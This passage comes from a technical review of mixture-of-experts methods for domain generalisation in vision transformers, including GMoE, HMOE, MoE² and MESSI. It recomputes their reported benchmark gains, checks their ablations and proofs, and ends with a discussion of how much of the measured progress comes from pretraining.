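The mistake raises DANN's average from 63.1 to 64.0 per cent, which puts it slightly above ERM instead of below. *HMOE* (Qu, Faney and colleagues, 2022) reprints a later version of the DomainBed results, which also gives DANN and ERM different scores on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. None of this affects the comparison between GMoE and the plain transformer.

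### Training on a single domain

Li and colleagues also trained models on one DomainNet domain at a time and tested them on the other five. Losses that enforce agreement between source domains can't be used here, so the test isolates the effect of architecture. They highlight the result for paintings, where GMoE's OOD "improvement" over a ResNet-50 is 42.3 per cent. That figure is an average of five relative gains:

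| Target | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | GMoE | GMoE's relative gain over ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 37.1 | 42.7 | 43.5 | 17% |
| Infograph | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.1 | 25% |
| Quickdraw | 2.2 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 141% |
| Real | 49.3 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 14% |
| Sketch | 33.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 14% |
| **Average** | **27.0** | **31.4** | **31.9** | **42%** |

Quickdraw accounts for two thirds of the 42 per cent average relative gain, although GMoE still misclassifies almost 95 per cent of the doodles. Without quickdraw, the average relative gain would be 18 per cent. GMoE's average accuracy is 4.9 percentage points higher than the ResNet-50's, and the experts account for only about 0.5 points of that difference.

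The other source domains give similar results. The next table shows the average accuracy over the five unseen domains for each source domain. The last column shows the experts' gain on new images from that source domain.

| Source | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | GMoE | Experts' gain on unseen domains | Experts' gain on the source domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 24.9 | 31.1 | 32.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
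| Infograph | 22.4 | 30.6 | 30.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Painting | 27.0 | 31.4 | 31.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Quickdraw | 7.5 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Real | 25.5 | 29.9 | 31.3 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Sketch | 28.7 | 33.4 | 33.3 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| **Average** | **22.7** | **27.9** | **28.5** | **0.6** | **0.7** |

Experts raised accuracy by about as many percentage points on the source domain as on unseen domains, as would be expected if they made the network slightly better at everything. The exception is training on real photographs, where nearly all the benefit appeared on unseen domains. Li and colleagues say that GMoE's gain is much larger on unseen domains than on the source domain, which is true of relative gains, since these are larger when accuracy starts low.

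### What other teams found

Two teams have published new runs of GMoE or close variants of it. Neither comparison includes a new run of the plain transformer, so the table uses Li and colleagues' scores for it. Differences of a few tenths of a point between teams therefore mean little.

| Model | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT-S | 86.2 | 79.7 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 |
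| GMoE, as first published | 88.1 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 48.5 | 48.7 |
| Rerun, linear router | 86.3 | 78.2 | 73.0 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Rerun, cosine router | 87.2 | 79.0 | 73.3 | 45.6 | 48.5 |
| Rerun, perturbed cosine router | 89.4 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 49.9 | 48.5 |
| DynMoE | 87.6 | 80.3 | 73.5 | – | 48.2 |

Nguyen and colleagues did the three reruns. They made the perturbed router by adding small constants to the lengths in the cosine router's formula. On average, their GMoE beat the plain transformer by 2.9 points with the perturbed router but by only 1.2 with the original cosine router. With a linear router, it averaged 65.4 per cent, no better than the plain transformer.

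More than half of the perturbed router's advantage over the ordinary cosine router comes from TerraIncognita, where accuracy rose by 4.3 points. Accuracy on PACS sketches also rose, from 75.9 to 82.7 per cent. On DomainNet, by far the largest of the five datasets, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. Dataset size can't fully explain these differences, because TerraIncognita is the second-largest dataset and had the largest gain. Size may explain part of them, since Nguyen and colleagues' theory concerns how many examples a model needs to recover its experts, and a benefit that disappears with plenty of data would fit that theory.

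*Dynamic Mixture of Experts* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces DynMoE, which does not need the number of experts fixed in advance. Each expert has a learned threshold and processes every patch that scores above it. If a patch scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three experts with thresholds of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, the first two process it and the layer averages their outputs with equal weight. When some training patches pass no threshold, the method adds an expert whose routing vector points in the average direction of those patches. It removes experts that no patch uses.

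Such a router could leave an unfamiliar patch unassigned instead of sending it to the wrong expert, but Guo and colleagues allow this only in training. At test time, a patch that passes no threshold goes to the expert with the highest score.

Two versions of DynMoE, which started with six experts and allowed up to eight, averaged 72.2 and 72.4 per cent on the four datasets other than TerraIncognita. The original GMoE averaged 72.8 on these datasets and the plain transformer 71.4, so DynMoE's experts add about one point. Guo and colleagues attribute DynMoE's shortfall against GMoE to random fluctuation. They also quote results from Qiu and colleagues (2023), whose carefully tuned GMoE scored 87.7 per cent on PACS, 79.6 on VLCS and 73.1 on OfficeHome. It beat the plain transformer by an average of 0.8 points on these three datasets, about half the gain Li and colleagues reported.

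The results for experts are least encouraging on VLCS. The plain transformer scores 79.7 per cent, higher than two of the table's five scores for models with experts and also higher than the tuned GMoE's score.

### One expert for each style

GMoE routes patches to experts that are meant to specialise in parts of objects. HMOE, by Qu and colleagues, routes whole images, and its experts are meant to specialise in domains. A ResNet-50 extracts the features, and each expert is a final layer that turns them into a label. A second network, the hypernetwork, generates each expert's weights from a list of 32 numbers, which lets the experts share what they learn.

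The router has its own small image encoder. An extra loss penalises this encoder for keeping information about the object's class, so that images group by style rather than subject. This reverses DANN's adversarial training, which removes information about the domain and keeps the class. Another loss gradually pushes the router towards sending each image to a single expert.

The router grouped images sensibly. On PACS, it separated the training styles without being given domain labels. On TerraIncognita it seemed to divide images by lighting, and on OfficeHome by background clutter.

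With one expert per source domain, HMOE averaged 68.9 per cent over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, the same as ERM. It gained 2.6 points on TerraIncognita but lost about as much in total on the other three. When Qu and colleagues trained the router on the true domain labels, the average fell to 67.5 per cent. They used one set of options throughout and did not tune HMOE, so a better version may exist. Still, dividing images by domain doesn't seem to be enough to improve accuracy on a new domain.

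Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with a larger transformer called Swin added 5.3 points, while the experts added about half a point. With Swin, ERM averaged 74.2 per cent and HMOE 74.7.

### Extra parameters as a rival explanation

GMoE has over 50 per cent more parameters than the plain ViT-S, and in two of its blocks each patch passes through two experts instead of one feed-forward network. Li and colleagues don't compare GMoE with a network of the same size without routing, so some of the 2.5 points could come from extra capacity.

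One control would double the width of the feed-forward networks in those two blocks, which would roughly match GMoE's computation per patch. Another would keep all six experts but assign patches to them by a fixed random rule, which would also match GMoE's number of parameters. If GMoE still did better than both, learned routing would be the likely reason.

Extra parameters don't guarantee a gain. The version of GMoE with experts in every second block, which adds about three times as many parameters, averaged 61.1 per cent, below the plain transformer's 65.5. This doesn't rule out a benefit from capacity, because that version may also have damaged the pretrained features.

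GMoE uses slightly more time and memory than the plain ViT-S. A training step took 0.98 seconds instead of 0.90, and memory use rose from 11.2 to 12.3 gigabytes.

### Small experts on a frozen backbone

Copying whole feed-forward networks is wasteful when the backbone is large and its pretrained features are already good. An adapter is a much smaller addition. The original weights W₀ stay frozen, and training changes only a correction:

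$$h=W_0x+BAx$$

In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), B and A are thin matrices. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, W₀ has 589,824 entries. With a rank of 2, B is 768 × 2 and A is 2 × 768, so together they have 3,072 entries. The correction can therefore change the layer's output in only two independent directions. KAdaptation, another kind of adapter, builds its correction by tiling scaled copies of small matrices into a large one.

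Lee, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization using Large Pretrained Models with Mixture-of-Adapters*, use adapters as experts. They attach several adapters of different ranks to the attention layers in every second block of a CLIP vision transformer, and a cosine router chooses among them for each patch. They reason that some domain shifts require larger changes to the network than others.

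On TerraIncognita, the patches assigned to one expert tended to follow the animal. In two pictures from the same camera, a dog and a cat stood in different places, and the expert's patches moved accordingly. Routing in these examples therefore depended on more than a patch's position in the image.

MoE² (short for "mixture of mixtures of experts") adds a second level of routing (Radwan, Soliman and colleagues, *MoE2*, AAAI 2026). It has several outer experts, each a complete mixture of adapters with parameters θ_k. It processes an image x as follows.

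1. A frozen CLIP encoder turns the image into an embedding.
2. The outer router compares the embedding with one learned vector per outer expert and converts the similarities into weights w_k(x) that add up to one.
3. The method averages the outer experts' parameters with these weights:

$$\tilde\theta(x)=\sum_k w_k(x)\,\theta_k$$

4. The backbone classifies the image once, using the averaged adapters. Within them, the inner router still assigns individual patches.

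If two outer experts have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, each adapter parameter is 0.7 times its value in the first expert plus 0.3 times its value in the second. Every image gets its own blend, but the large backbone processes each image only once with adapters in place.

### How much of the gain comes from the mixture?

The next table gives average accuracy over the five standard datasets for CLIP's ViT-B/16. LAION-2B is a public set of about two billion captioned images, and OpenAI trained its own CLIP on private data.

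| What training changes | Pretraining data | Trainable parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | LAION-2B | 85.8 million | 67.1 |
| Single LoRA adapters | LAION-2B | 0.11 million | 74.7 |
| Mixture of LoRA adapters | LAION-2B | 1.5 million | 75.9 |
| Single KAdaptation adapters | LAION-2B | 0.14 million | 77.1 |
| Mixture of KAdaptation adapters | LAION-2B | 1.5 million | 77.3 |
| MoE² | LAION-2B | 7.5 million | 78.1 |
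| All weights | OpenAI | 85.8 million | 61.1 |
| Bias terms only | OpenAI | 0.1 million | 75.4 |
| Mixture of KAdaptation adapters | OpenAI | 1.5 million | 75.7 |

MoE² scores 11 points above full fine-tuning. Single KAdaptation adapters account for 10 of those points, and the two levels of experts together add the other one. Radwan and colleagues give the single adapters' score of 77.1 per cent in their text but omit it from their main results table, where the highest score for a simple adapter is LoRA's 74.7. From the table alone, the experts would appear to add 3.4 points.

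The gain from a single level of experts depends on the adapter. With KAdaptation the gain is 0.2 points, and most of it comes from a 0.9-point rise on TerraIncognita that is smaller than the standard error there. With LoRA, Lee and colleagues report a gain of 1.2 points, but the mixture's scores on the five datasets average 76.1, which would make the gain about 1.5. On OpenAI's CLIP, the mixture beat training the bias terms alone (the constants each layer adds to its output) by only 0.3 points. In all these cases, leaving most of the pretrained weights unchanged mattered far more than routing.

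The choice of CLIP model also matters, but Radwan and colleagues label every CLIP row in their main table "CLIP". Their scores for full fine-tuning and LoRA are identical to Lee and colleagues' results with LAION-2B pretraining, and a second table lists MoE² as pretrained on LAION-2B too, so the comparison of 67.1, 74.7 and 78.1 per cent is fair in this respect. Other rows are not comparable. VL2V-SD, which also uses CLIP's text encoder, scored 77.7 per cent starting from OpenAI's model, according to Lee and colleagues. With the same mixture of adapters, OpenAI's model scored 1.6 points lower than the LAION-2B one, so VL2V-SD might match or beat MoE² if it also started from the LAION-2B model.

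Lee and colleagues found the opposite of GMoE on where to place experts. Their mixture averaged 77.3 per cent with experts in every second block and 75.9 per cent with experts only in the last two. Their experts are adapters, which leave the original layers in place, so this result supports the suspicion that GMoE's early experts did harm by disturbing pretrained features. However, placing adapters in fewer blocks also cuts trainable parameters from 1.5 million to 0.5 million, which may explain part of the drop.

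### A theory about outputs for a method that mixes parameters

Radwan and colleagues support MoE² with a lemma about its outer router. Let S_y(x) list the probabilities that the separate experts give to the correct label y, let w be the router's weights, and let p be the ideal weights. The extra cross-entropy loss caused by imperfect routing is then

$$\log\frac{p(x)\cdot S_y(x)}{w(x)\cdot S_y(x)}$$

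If two experts assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct label, ideal weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a combined probability of 0.78, and equal weights give 0.60. Using equal weights therefore increases the loss by ln(0.78/0.60), or about 0.26.

The proof assumes that the final prediction is w · S_y, a weighted average of the experts' outputs. MoE² averages their parameters instead, which can give a very different result in a nonlinear network. For example, suppose two experts have LoRA adapters in which B and A are single numbers, with B = A = 1 in one and B = A = −1 in the other. Both adapters multiply the input by 1, so averaging their outputs changes nothing. Averaging their parameters with equal weights gives B = A = 0, so the merged adapter always outputs 0.

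The lemma therefore doesn't cover MoE² as built. It could hold approximately if the outer experts' parameters stay close enough that the network's output changes almost linearly between them. This is also the condition under which averaging weights resembles averaging predictions. Radwan and colleagues add only very small random noise to the experts' parameters at the start of training, which may keep them close. But the closer the experts are, the less the router's choice between them affects the output.

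The main theorem for MoE² has a further problem. It splits the target loss into the loss of the ideal mixture, the routing error from the lemma, and a penalty for a mismatch between the network and the target domain. But averaging the lemma over all target images shows that the first two terms already add up to the full loss. If the lemma holds, the third term must be zero, so the theorem can't show that MoE² reduces it.

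The argument that the router approaches the ideal weights as the number of experts grows also has little practical use. The squared error shrinks in proportion to K^(−4/(d+4)), where K is the number of experts and d is the length of the embedding. CLIP's embeddings have 512 numbers, so halving the error would take 2¹²⁹ times as many experts.

None of this affects the measured accuracy. MoE² beats Lee and colleagues' mixture by 0.8 points on average, and Radwan and colleagues checked whether its extra parameters explain the difference. On OfficeHome, they gradually enlarged the ordinary mixture of adapters from 1.3 to 10.7 million parameters. Its accuracy levelled off below that of MoE² with 7.4 million, so size alone does not explain the lead on that dataset. But that lead is only 0.3 points in the main results. Most of the average gain comes from TerraIncognita, where the lead is 3.4 points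 and they did not run this check.

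## What happens when expert routing and a new loss are combined?

Expert routing and redesigned losses combine less well than their separate gains suggest. Two losses that match gradients across domains each lowered GMoE's average accuracy, while weight averaging, which leaves the loss unchanged, raised it by 0.6 points. MESSI, a newer method, uses a loss designed around the router. It beats GMoE by 2 points in its designers' own tests, but their measurements don't support their explanation for the gain.

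### GMoE with Fish, Fishr and SWAD

Li and colleagues say that GMoE complements existing domain-generalisation methods and improves substantially when trained with them. Their main evidence is from DomainNet, where GMoE scored 48.7 per cent with ordinary training (ERM), 48.8 with Fish and 49.6 with SWAD. Fish rewards gradients that point the same way in different domains. On a ResNet-50, it had scored 42.7 per cent, 1.5 points above ERM, but its gain with GMoE was only 0.1 points, which is within the margin of error.

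GMoE with Fish and the ResNet-50 with Fish differ by six points. This difference reflects the change of backbone, and GMoE's longer training on DomainNet probably inflates it.

An appendix covers all five standard datasets and adds Fishr. The table gives average OOD accuracy in per cent, recalculated from the scores on each dataset.

| Training method | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | GMoE | Experts' gain over ViT-S |
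|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.8 | 65.5 | 67.9 | 2.5 |
| Fish | 64.0 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 1.8 |
| Fishr | 64.2 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 1.1 |
| SWAD | 66.9 | 67.4 | 68.5 | 1.1 |

The claim holds in the sense that experts help with every training method. But adding Fish lowered GMoE's overall accuracy by 0.7 points, and adding Fishr lowered it by 1.2. The main text shows results only for DomainNet, which is also the only dataset on which Fish did not lower GMoE's accuracy. Fishr's largest drop was 2.9 points, on TerraIncognita. SWAD raised accuracy on all five datasets, by 0.3 to 0.9 points.

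### Why the gains don't add up

Averaged over the five datasets, SWAD adds 1.9 points to the plain transformer and expert routing adds 2.5. Together they add 3.0, about two thirds of the sum of their separate gains. Most of the shortfall comes from TerraIncognita, where SWAD alone adds 4.9 points, expert routing alone 6.5, and both together 7.1. Either method alone makes up most of the plain transformer's deficit on that dataset. On the other four datasets, SWAD alone adds an average of 1.2 points, expert routing alone 1.5, and both together 2.0.

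Fish may also conflict with routing. If one expert receives only patches from cartoons, photographs produce no gradient for its weights, so the product that Fish maximises is zero for that expert. That product can increase only if several domains use the same expert. This conflict doesn't explain the larger loss with Fishr, which compares gradients only in the final layer, where all images share the same weights.

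Methods that average or perturb weights face a different difficulty with routers. *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (Rokah, Veress and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary classifier head with heads made of eight small experts. All the models had the same ResNet-18 backbone and number of parameters. Close to the trained weights, the loss on training images was flatter with sparse experts than with the ordinary head (a largest curvature of 0.72 against 2.38). With larger changes to the weights, however, the loss rose faster in the expert models, because a small change can send an image to a different expert. Flatness measured very close to the trained weights is therefore less reassuring in a model with a router. SWAD still helped GMoE on every dataset, so any such rises in loss were evidently not severe there.

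The same study provides a size-matched control, which GMoE lacks. Experts raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points, but only on CIFAR-10 images from the same distribution as the training set.

### The argument for agreement within subsets

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) propose MESSI in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*. (They are a different team from the Nguyen and colleagues who modified GMoE's cosine router.) They argue that some useful features are stable in only some source domains. For instance, fur might identify an animal in photographs and paintings but not in sketches. A loss that enforces agreement across all three would discard fur, whereas an expert for photographs and paintings could keep it.

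Their theory starts from an objective for features Z, labels Y and a set K of source domains:

$$J_K(\phi)=I(Z;Y)-\lambda\sum_{i<j}I\big(Z;D\mid Y,\ D\in\{i,j\}\big)$$

I is mutual information, and D is the domain an image comes from. The first term rewards features that reveal the label. Each term in the sum measures how much the features reveal about which of two domains an image came from, given its label. That term is zero exactly when the features of every class have the same distribution in both domains.

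Adding domains adds penalties, none of which can be negative. Three domains form 3 pairs, and 17 domains form 136. The best achievable value of the objective therefore cannot rise as domains are added. If the best features also satisfy every agreement condition exactly, all the penalties are zero and the objective equals I(Z;Y), so the information about the label cannot rise either.

### What the theorems assume

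The proof treats I(Z;Y) as unchanged when a domain is added. But if I(Z;Y) is measured on the pooled source images, adding a domain changes the pool, and a domain with clear images could raise I(Z;Y). The theorem also requires exact agreement for every set of domains, which real features may not satisfy. In the SaCRL experiments, a statistical test rejected every agreement condition on PACS.

A network may need to lose information about the source labels to become more accurate on the target data. In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label in 85 per cent of the pooled source images and so carries 0.39 bits of information about it. The digit matches in 75 per cent and carries 0.19 bits. Replacing colour with the digit halves the information but raises target accuracy from 10 to 75 per cent.

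In a second theorem, Nguyen and colleagues state that agreement within subsets can preserve information that global agreement may discard. The proof uses four domains and two features. In domains 1 and 2, the first feature equals the label, which is +1 or −1, and the second is noise. In domains 3 and 4, the features swap roles. Neither feature has the same relationship to the label in all four domains, so Nguyen and colleagues conclude that global agreement must suppress at least one of them.

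However, a network can combine the two features. Suppose the noise is also +1 or −1, with equal probability. When the label is +1, the sum of the features is 2 half the time and 0 half the time in every domain, so the sum satisfies global agreement. Predicting from the sum, and guessing when it is zero, gives 75 per cent accuracy, the best possible from the image alone if the two pairs of domains are equally common. Separate experts would reach 100 per cent only if the router could identify the image's pair of domains, and MESSI's router receives only image features. If the noise looked different from the signal, a router could pick the informative feature, but so could a single flexible network. The example shows that knowing the domain helps, much as the theory of posterior drift does, but it gives little reason to expect an advantage from experts.

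### The loss, term by term

MESSI attaches six experts to the end of an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-S/16. The router gives each expert a share of the whole image, whereas GMoE routes individual patches. (One appendix describes GMoE-style layers inside the transformer, but the reported 7.09 million extra parameters fit six experts at the end.) The training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{ERM}}+0.01\,L_{\text{align}}+0.02\,\big(L_{\text{conf}}+L_{\text{bal}}+L_{\text{div}}\big)$$

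The alignment loss compares the features that expert m produces for class c in domains i and j:

$$L_{\text{align}}=\sum_{m,\,c}\ \sum_{i<j}a_{ijc}^{(m)}\,W\big(Z_{i,c}^{(m)},Z_{j,c}^{(m)}\big),\qquad a_{ijc}^{(m)}=\sigma\big(4\rho_{i,c}^{(m)}\big)\,\sigma\big(4\rho_{j,c}^{(m)}\big)$$

W is an optimal-transport distance, which pairs the two sets of features so that the average squared distance between pairs is as small as possible. If one domain has feature values 0 and 2 and the other has 1 and 3, the best matching pairs 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, at an average squared distance of 1. MESSI adds a small term that smooths the matching. The number ρ is the average share of that class in that domain that the router gives to the expert, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

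Suppose one expert receives 90 per cent of the routing weight for cartoon dogs, 80 per cent for sketched dogs and 10 per cent for photographed dogs. Its alignment weights are:

| Pair of domains | Expert's shares | Alignment weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoons and sketches | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.94 |
| Cartoons and photographs | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Sketches and photographs | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.58 |

The expert aligns cartoons with sketches more strongly than either with photographs. But the selection is soft, because even an expert that receives no dogs has a weight of 0.25, and the largest possible weight is 0.96. If one expert handles every dog, the other five have a combined weight of 1.25 for each pair, so more than half of the total weight falls on experts that contribute nothing to classifying dogs.

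The remaining terms shape the routing and the experts' outputs. L_conf is the entropy of the router's shares for each image, which is lowest when one expert receives everything. L_bal sums the squared differences between each expert's average share and one sixth, so it is zero when the experts are used equally. L_div penalises pairs of experts whose outputs point in similar directions.

### The controls on PACS

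Nguyen and colleagues trained several versions of the same six-expert architecture. The table gives each version's OOD accuracy on PACS in per cent. "Routing losses" means the confidence and balance terms.

| Training loss | PACS |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 89.1 |
| Alignment of all domain pairs, with routing and diversity losses | 87.1 |
| Alignment of random pairs, with routing and diversity losses | 87.0 |
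| Routing and diversity losses, no alignment | 86.9 |
| Routing-based alignment only | 88.6 |
| Routing-based alignment and diversity loss | 89.0 |
| Full MESSI | 90.9 |

They conclude that global and random alignment harm an expert model, since both score about two points below the ordinary loss. But both controls also include the routing and diversity losses, which on their own lower accuracy to 86.9 per cent. Adding global or random alignment to those losses makes almost no difference.

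Routing-based alignment, by contrast, adds 4.0 points when the other losses are present but subtracts 0.5 when they are absent. Only the full combination beats ordinary training, by 1.8 points. Such a strong interaction is possible, because weighting alignment by routing means little if every image is spread over all six experts. The result is also fragile. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the alignment weight on one PACS split, target accuracy was 91.7 per cent at 0.01, the weight they use throughout, and 89.2 at each of 0, 0.001 and 0.1. At a weight of 10 it fell to 16.1 per cent, close to chance for seven classes.

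On PACS, MESSI's architecture and its new loss contribute equally to its 3.6-point lead over GMoE. In the same paper, GMoE scored 87.3 per cent, MESSI's architecture with the ordinary loss scored 1.8 points higher, and the new loss added another 1.8 points.

### Do the experts divide up the domains?

MESSI's explanation requires different experts to handle different groups of domains, but on PACS this hardly happened. For each class, the router's choices were almost identical across the source domains. Nguyen and colleagues measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and got about 0.00001.

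One expert also seems to have handled nearly all the images. The standard deviation of the six experts' average shares was 0.36, and sending every image to a single expert would give 0.37. Roughly 90 to 97 per cent of the images went to one expert, depending on which formula for the standard deviation was used. The balance loss was probably too weak to prevent this, since it can add at most 0.017 to the training loss. If one expert handles all the domains, aligning the domains it handles is the same as aligning all of them.

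The correlation between MESSI's alignment weights and those of the global control doesn't show that the two group the domains differently. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.20 on all four datasets they tested, and they offer this as further evidence that MESSI finds a distinctive structure. But two six-expert models that each send every image to a single expert have exactly this correlation if they use differently numbered experts, and the numbering is arbitrary.

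On OfficeHome, MESSI's experts produced more distinct outputs than GMoE's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01 compared with 0.92. This is expected, because MESSI's loss penalises similarity. About 38 per cent of MESSI's experts were still almost unused on that dataset, compared with 54 per cent of GMoE's. These results do not undermine the measured accuracy, but they leave the reason for the gain unclear.

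### Accuracy on the larger benchmarks

The next table compares models with the same backbone on the four standard datasets that Nguyen and colleagues used, which exclude VLCS.

| Model | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S with ERM | 86.2 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 61.9 |
| GMoE, their score | 87.3 | 73.5 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 64.2 |
| MESSI with a cheaper distance | 89.3 | 74.0 | 47.5 | 46.2 | 64.3 |
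| MESSI | 90.9 | 76.1 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 66.2 |

MESSI leads GMoE by 2.0 points here, and by about 1.4 points when compared with GMoE's originally published scores, which average 64.9 per cent. On DomainNet, the published GMoE score is 48.7 per cent, and MESSI does not beat it. In Li and colleagues' tests, GMoE with SWAD averages 65.5 per cent on these four datasets, and its loss needs no domain labels.

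The version of MESSI that needs less compute replaces optimal transport with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares average similarities within and between the two sets of features. It selects domain pairs as the full version does but scores almost the same as GMoE. Most of MESSI's lead therefore depends on how it measures the distance between domains, which is unrelated to subsets.

The gain is larger on iWildCam, which has 243 training cameras. On images from new cameras, MESSI scored 33.2 out of 100 and GMoE scored 26.7, a lead of 6.5 points for MESSI. It also led by 3.9 points on familiar cameras, so part of the benefit seems to be better classification in general. The comparison doesn't include a plain transformer or a version of MESSI without alignment.

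All these results come from MESSI's own designers, who acknowledge that the alignment signal may be noisy when there are few source domains or classes are unevenly distributed. They ran most of their controls on PACS, which has only three source domains for each target.

### Adding more source domains

Nguyen and colleagues tested their argument about growing numbers of domains on rotated, coloured digits. Each source domain had its own combination of rotation and how reliably colour predicted the label. In the target domain, colour was unrelated to the label. They increased the number of source domains from 3 to 17 while keeping the total number of training images fixed.

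| Source domains | CORAL, weakest penalty | CORAL, strongest penalty | MESSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| 7 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 74.0 |
| 9 | 72.0 | 64.9 | 75.3 |
| 17 | 69.4 | 59.8 | 73.5 |

CORAL's accuracy dropped by 2.6 points from its peak with the weakest penalty and by 7.9 with the strongest. This supports the claim that strict agreement reduces accuracy more as the number of domains grows. MESSI dropped by only 1.9 points. It had also reached about 75 per cent, which is the practical ceiling because the labels contain the same random flips as in Colored MNIST.

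The experiment doesn't show that MESSI's alignment loss was responsible for the result, because it includes neither ERM nor an expert model with an ordinary loss. ERM might do well here. The source domains are drawn from a set where colour agrees with the label in some domains and opposes it in others, so with many source domains these relations largely cancel when the images are pooled. Using colour would then do little to reduce ERM's training loss.

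### The cost of training

On PACS, MESSI took 12.4 times as long per training step as ERM with a ResNet-50, and 6.1 times as long as GMoE, which has the same backbone as MESSI. Nearly all the extra time goes to computing optimal-transport distances for every expert and every pair of domains that share a class in the batch. The faster version of MESSI took 4.2 times as long per step as ERM with the ResNet-50.

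MESSI uses the alignment loss only during training, and it classifies images slightly faster than GMoE. However, training it takes about as long as training six GMoE networks. Nguyen and colleagues don't test whether averaging the predictions of six such networks would work as well. They also report that training GMoE with SAGM, the flatness method, takes 4.1 times as long as training the ResNet-50, but they give no accuracy for that combination.

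### Architecture and loss are hard to separate

Most sparse expert models have a modified loss even before anyone adds Fish or MESSI's alignment term. GMoE "with ERM" includes importance and load losses that stop its router from overusing a few experts. The usual comparison between GMoE and a plain transformer therefore changes both the architecture and the loss, although the importance and load terms do not compare domains.

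How inputs are balanced across experts can affect what the experts learn. *Function Over Form* (2026), a paper on expert language models, cites a finding by Qiu and colleagues that balancing each device's small share of a batch separately hinders specialisation, because a device that happens to receive similar inputs must still spread them over all the experts. Balancing over the combined batch allows more specialisation. The paper also describes a DeepSeek method that replaces the balancing loss with a bias added to each expert's routing score and adjusted according to how heavily the model uses that expert. Applying this method to GMoE would be one way to test routing without an auxiliary loss.

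Other designers add losses to make experts differ. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) combines the usual balancing loss with an orthogonality loss and a variance loss. Nguyen and colleagues object that its orthogonality loss can reach its minimum if all experts output zero, and MESSI rescales the outputs to avoid this. *GNN-MoE* (2025) instead changes the routing, using a graph neural network, which passes information between connected patches, to assign patches to adapters in a vision transformer.

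MoE², the two-level mixture of adapters on a frozen CLIP backbone, also combines routing with extra losses. One of them pushes apart the learned vectors that represent its outer experts:

$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{K(K+1)}\sum_{k\ne j}\exp\big(-\lVert v_k-v_j\rVert^2\big)$$

Two vectors contribute 0.37 to the sum at a distance of 1, but only 0.02 at a distance of 2. Radwan and colleagues call this kind of loss critical for accurate routing. On OfficeHome, however, accuracy stayed between 90.8 and 91.0 per cent as they varied the loss's weight from 0.1 to 0.6. They did not report results for a weight of zero, so the experiment can't show whether MoE² needs the loss.

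## How much of the progress comes from pretraining?

By a rough count, half of the rise in benchmark scores since DomainBed comes from better pretraining. ERM with a ResNet-50 averages about 64 per cent over the five standard datasets. A public version of CLIP reaches 71.5 per cent without any training on them, and the best fine-tuning method that Teterwak and colleagues tried on the same model raises this to 78.1. The share from pretraining is larger on some datasets. On OfficeHome, ERM with a ResNet-50 scores about 67.5 per cent, CLIP alone scores 82.4, and *SHED* (2026), a CLIP-based method, scores 87.7.

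Another possible explanation for the progress of newer methods is that they start from models pretrained on images like the test images. Domain generalisation requires an unseen target, but *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition does not mention pretrained weights. When Teterwak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights, using weight averaging, it scored only 28.0 per cent.

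CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained the original on 400 million captioned images from the web. The networks turn a batch of images and captions into embeddings, and a contrastive loss trains them to make each image's embedding more similar to that of its own caption than to those of the others. In a batch of 16,384 pairs, each image is compared with 16,383 wrong captions. To classify an image without further training (zero-shot classification), CLIP picks the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image's. The training images don't need class labels, so they can cover much of the web, including its cartoons and sketches.

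### Accuracy on the line

A network can score higher on unfamiliar images because it is a better classifier in general. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) compared more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, on familiar and unfamiliar test sets. For many shifts, accuracy on the familiar images predicted accuracy on the unfamiliar ones almost perfectly. The results fell on a straight line when both accuracies were plotted on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. On FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, the line explained 98 per cent of the variation among 162 models. Changing the architecture, the training length or the number of training images shifted both accuracies together, so the model stayed on the same line.

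Effective robustness measures how far a model f lies above the line:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

Here acc_ID is accuracy on familiar images, and β gives the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from it. By this standard, a method may have made the network more accurate overall without making it more robust if it raises accuracy as much on the source domain as on other domains, as GMoE's experts mostly did in the single-source tests.

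The pattern has exceptions. On the tissue slides of Camelyon17, networks with 95 per cent accuracy at hospitals seen in training scored from about 50 to 95 per cent at a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that wrong training labels can also break the pattern. On a version of FMoW with a spurious correlation and noisy labels, the pattern disappeared when networks fitted the noisy labels completely, but held when training stopped early.

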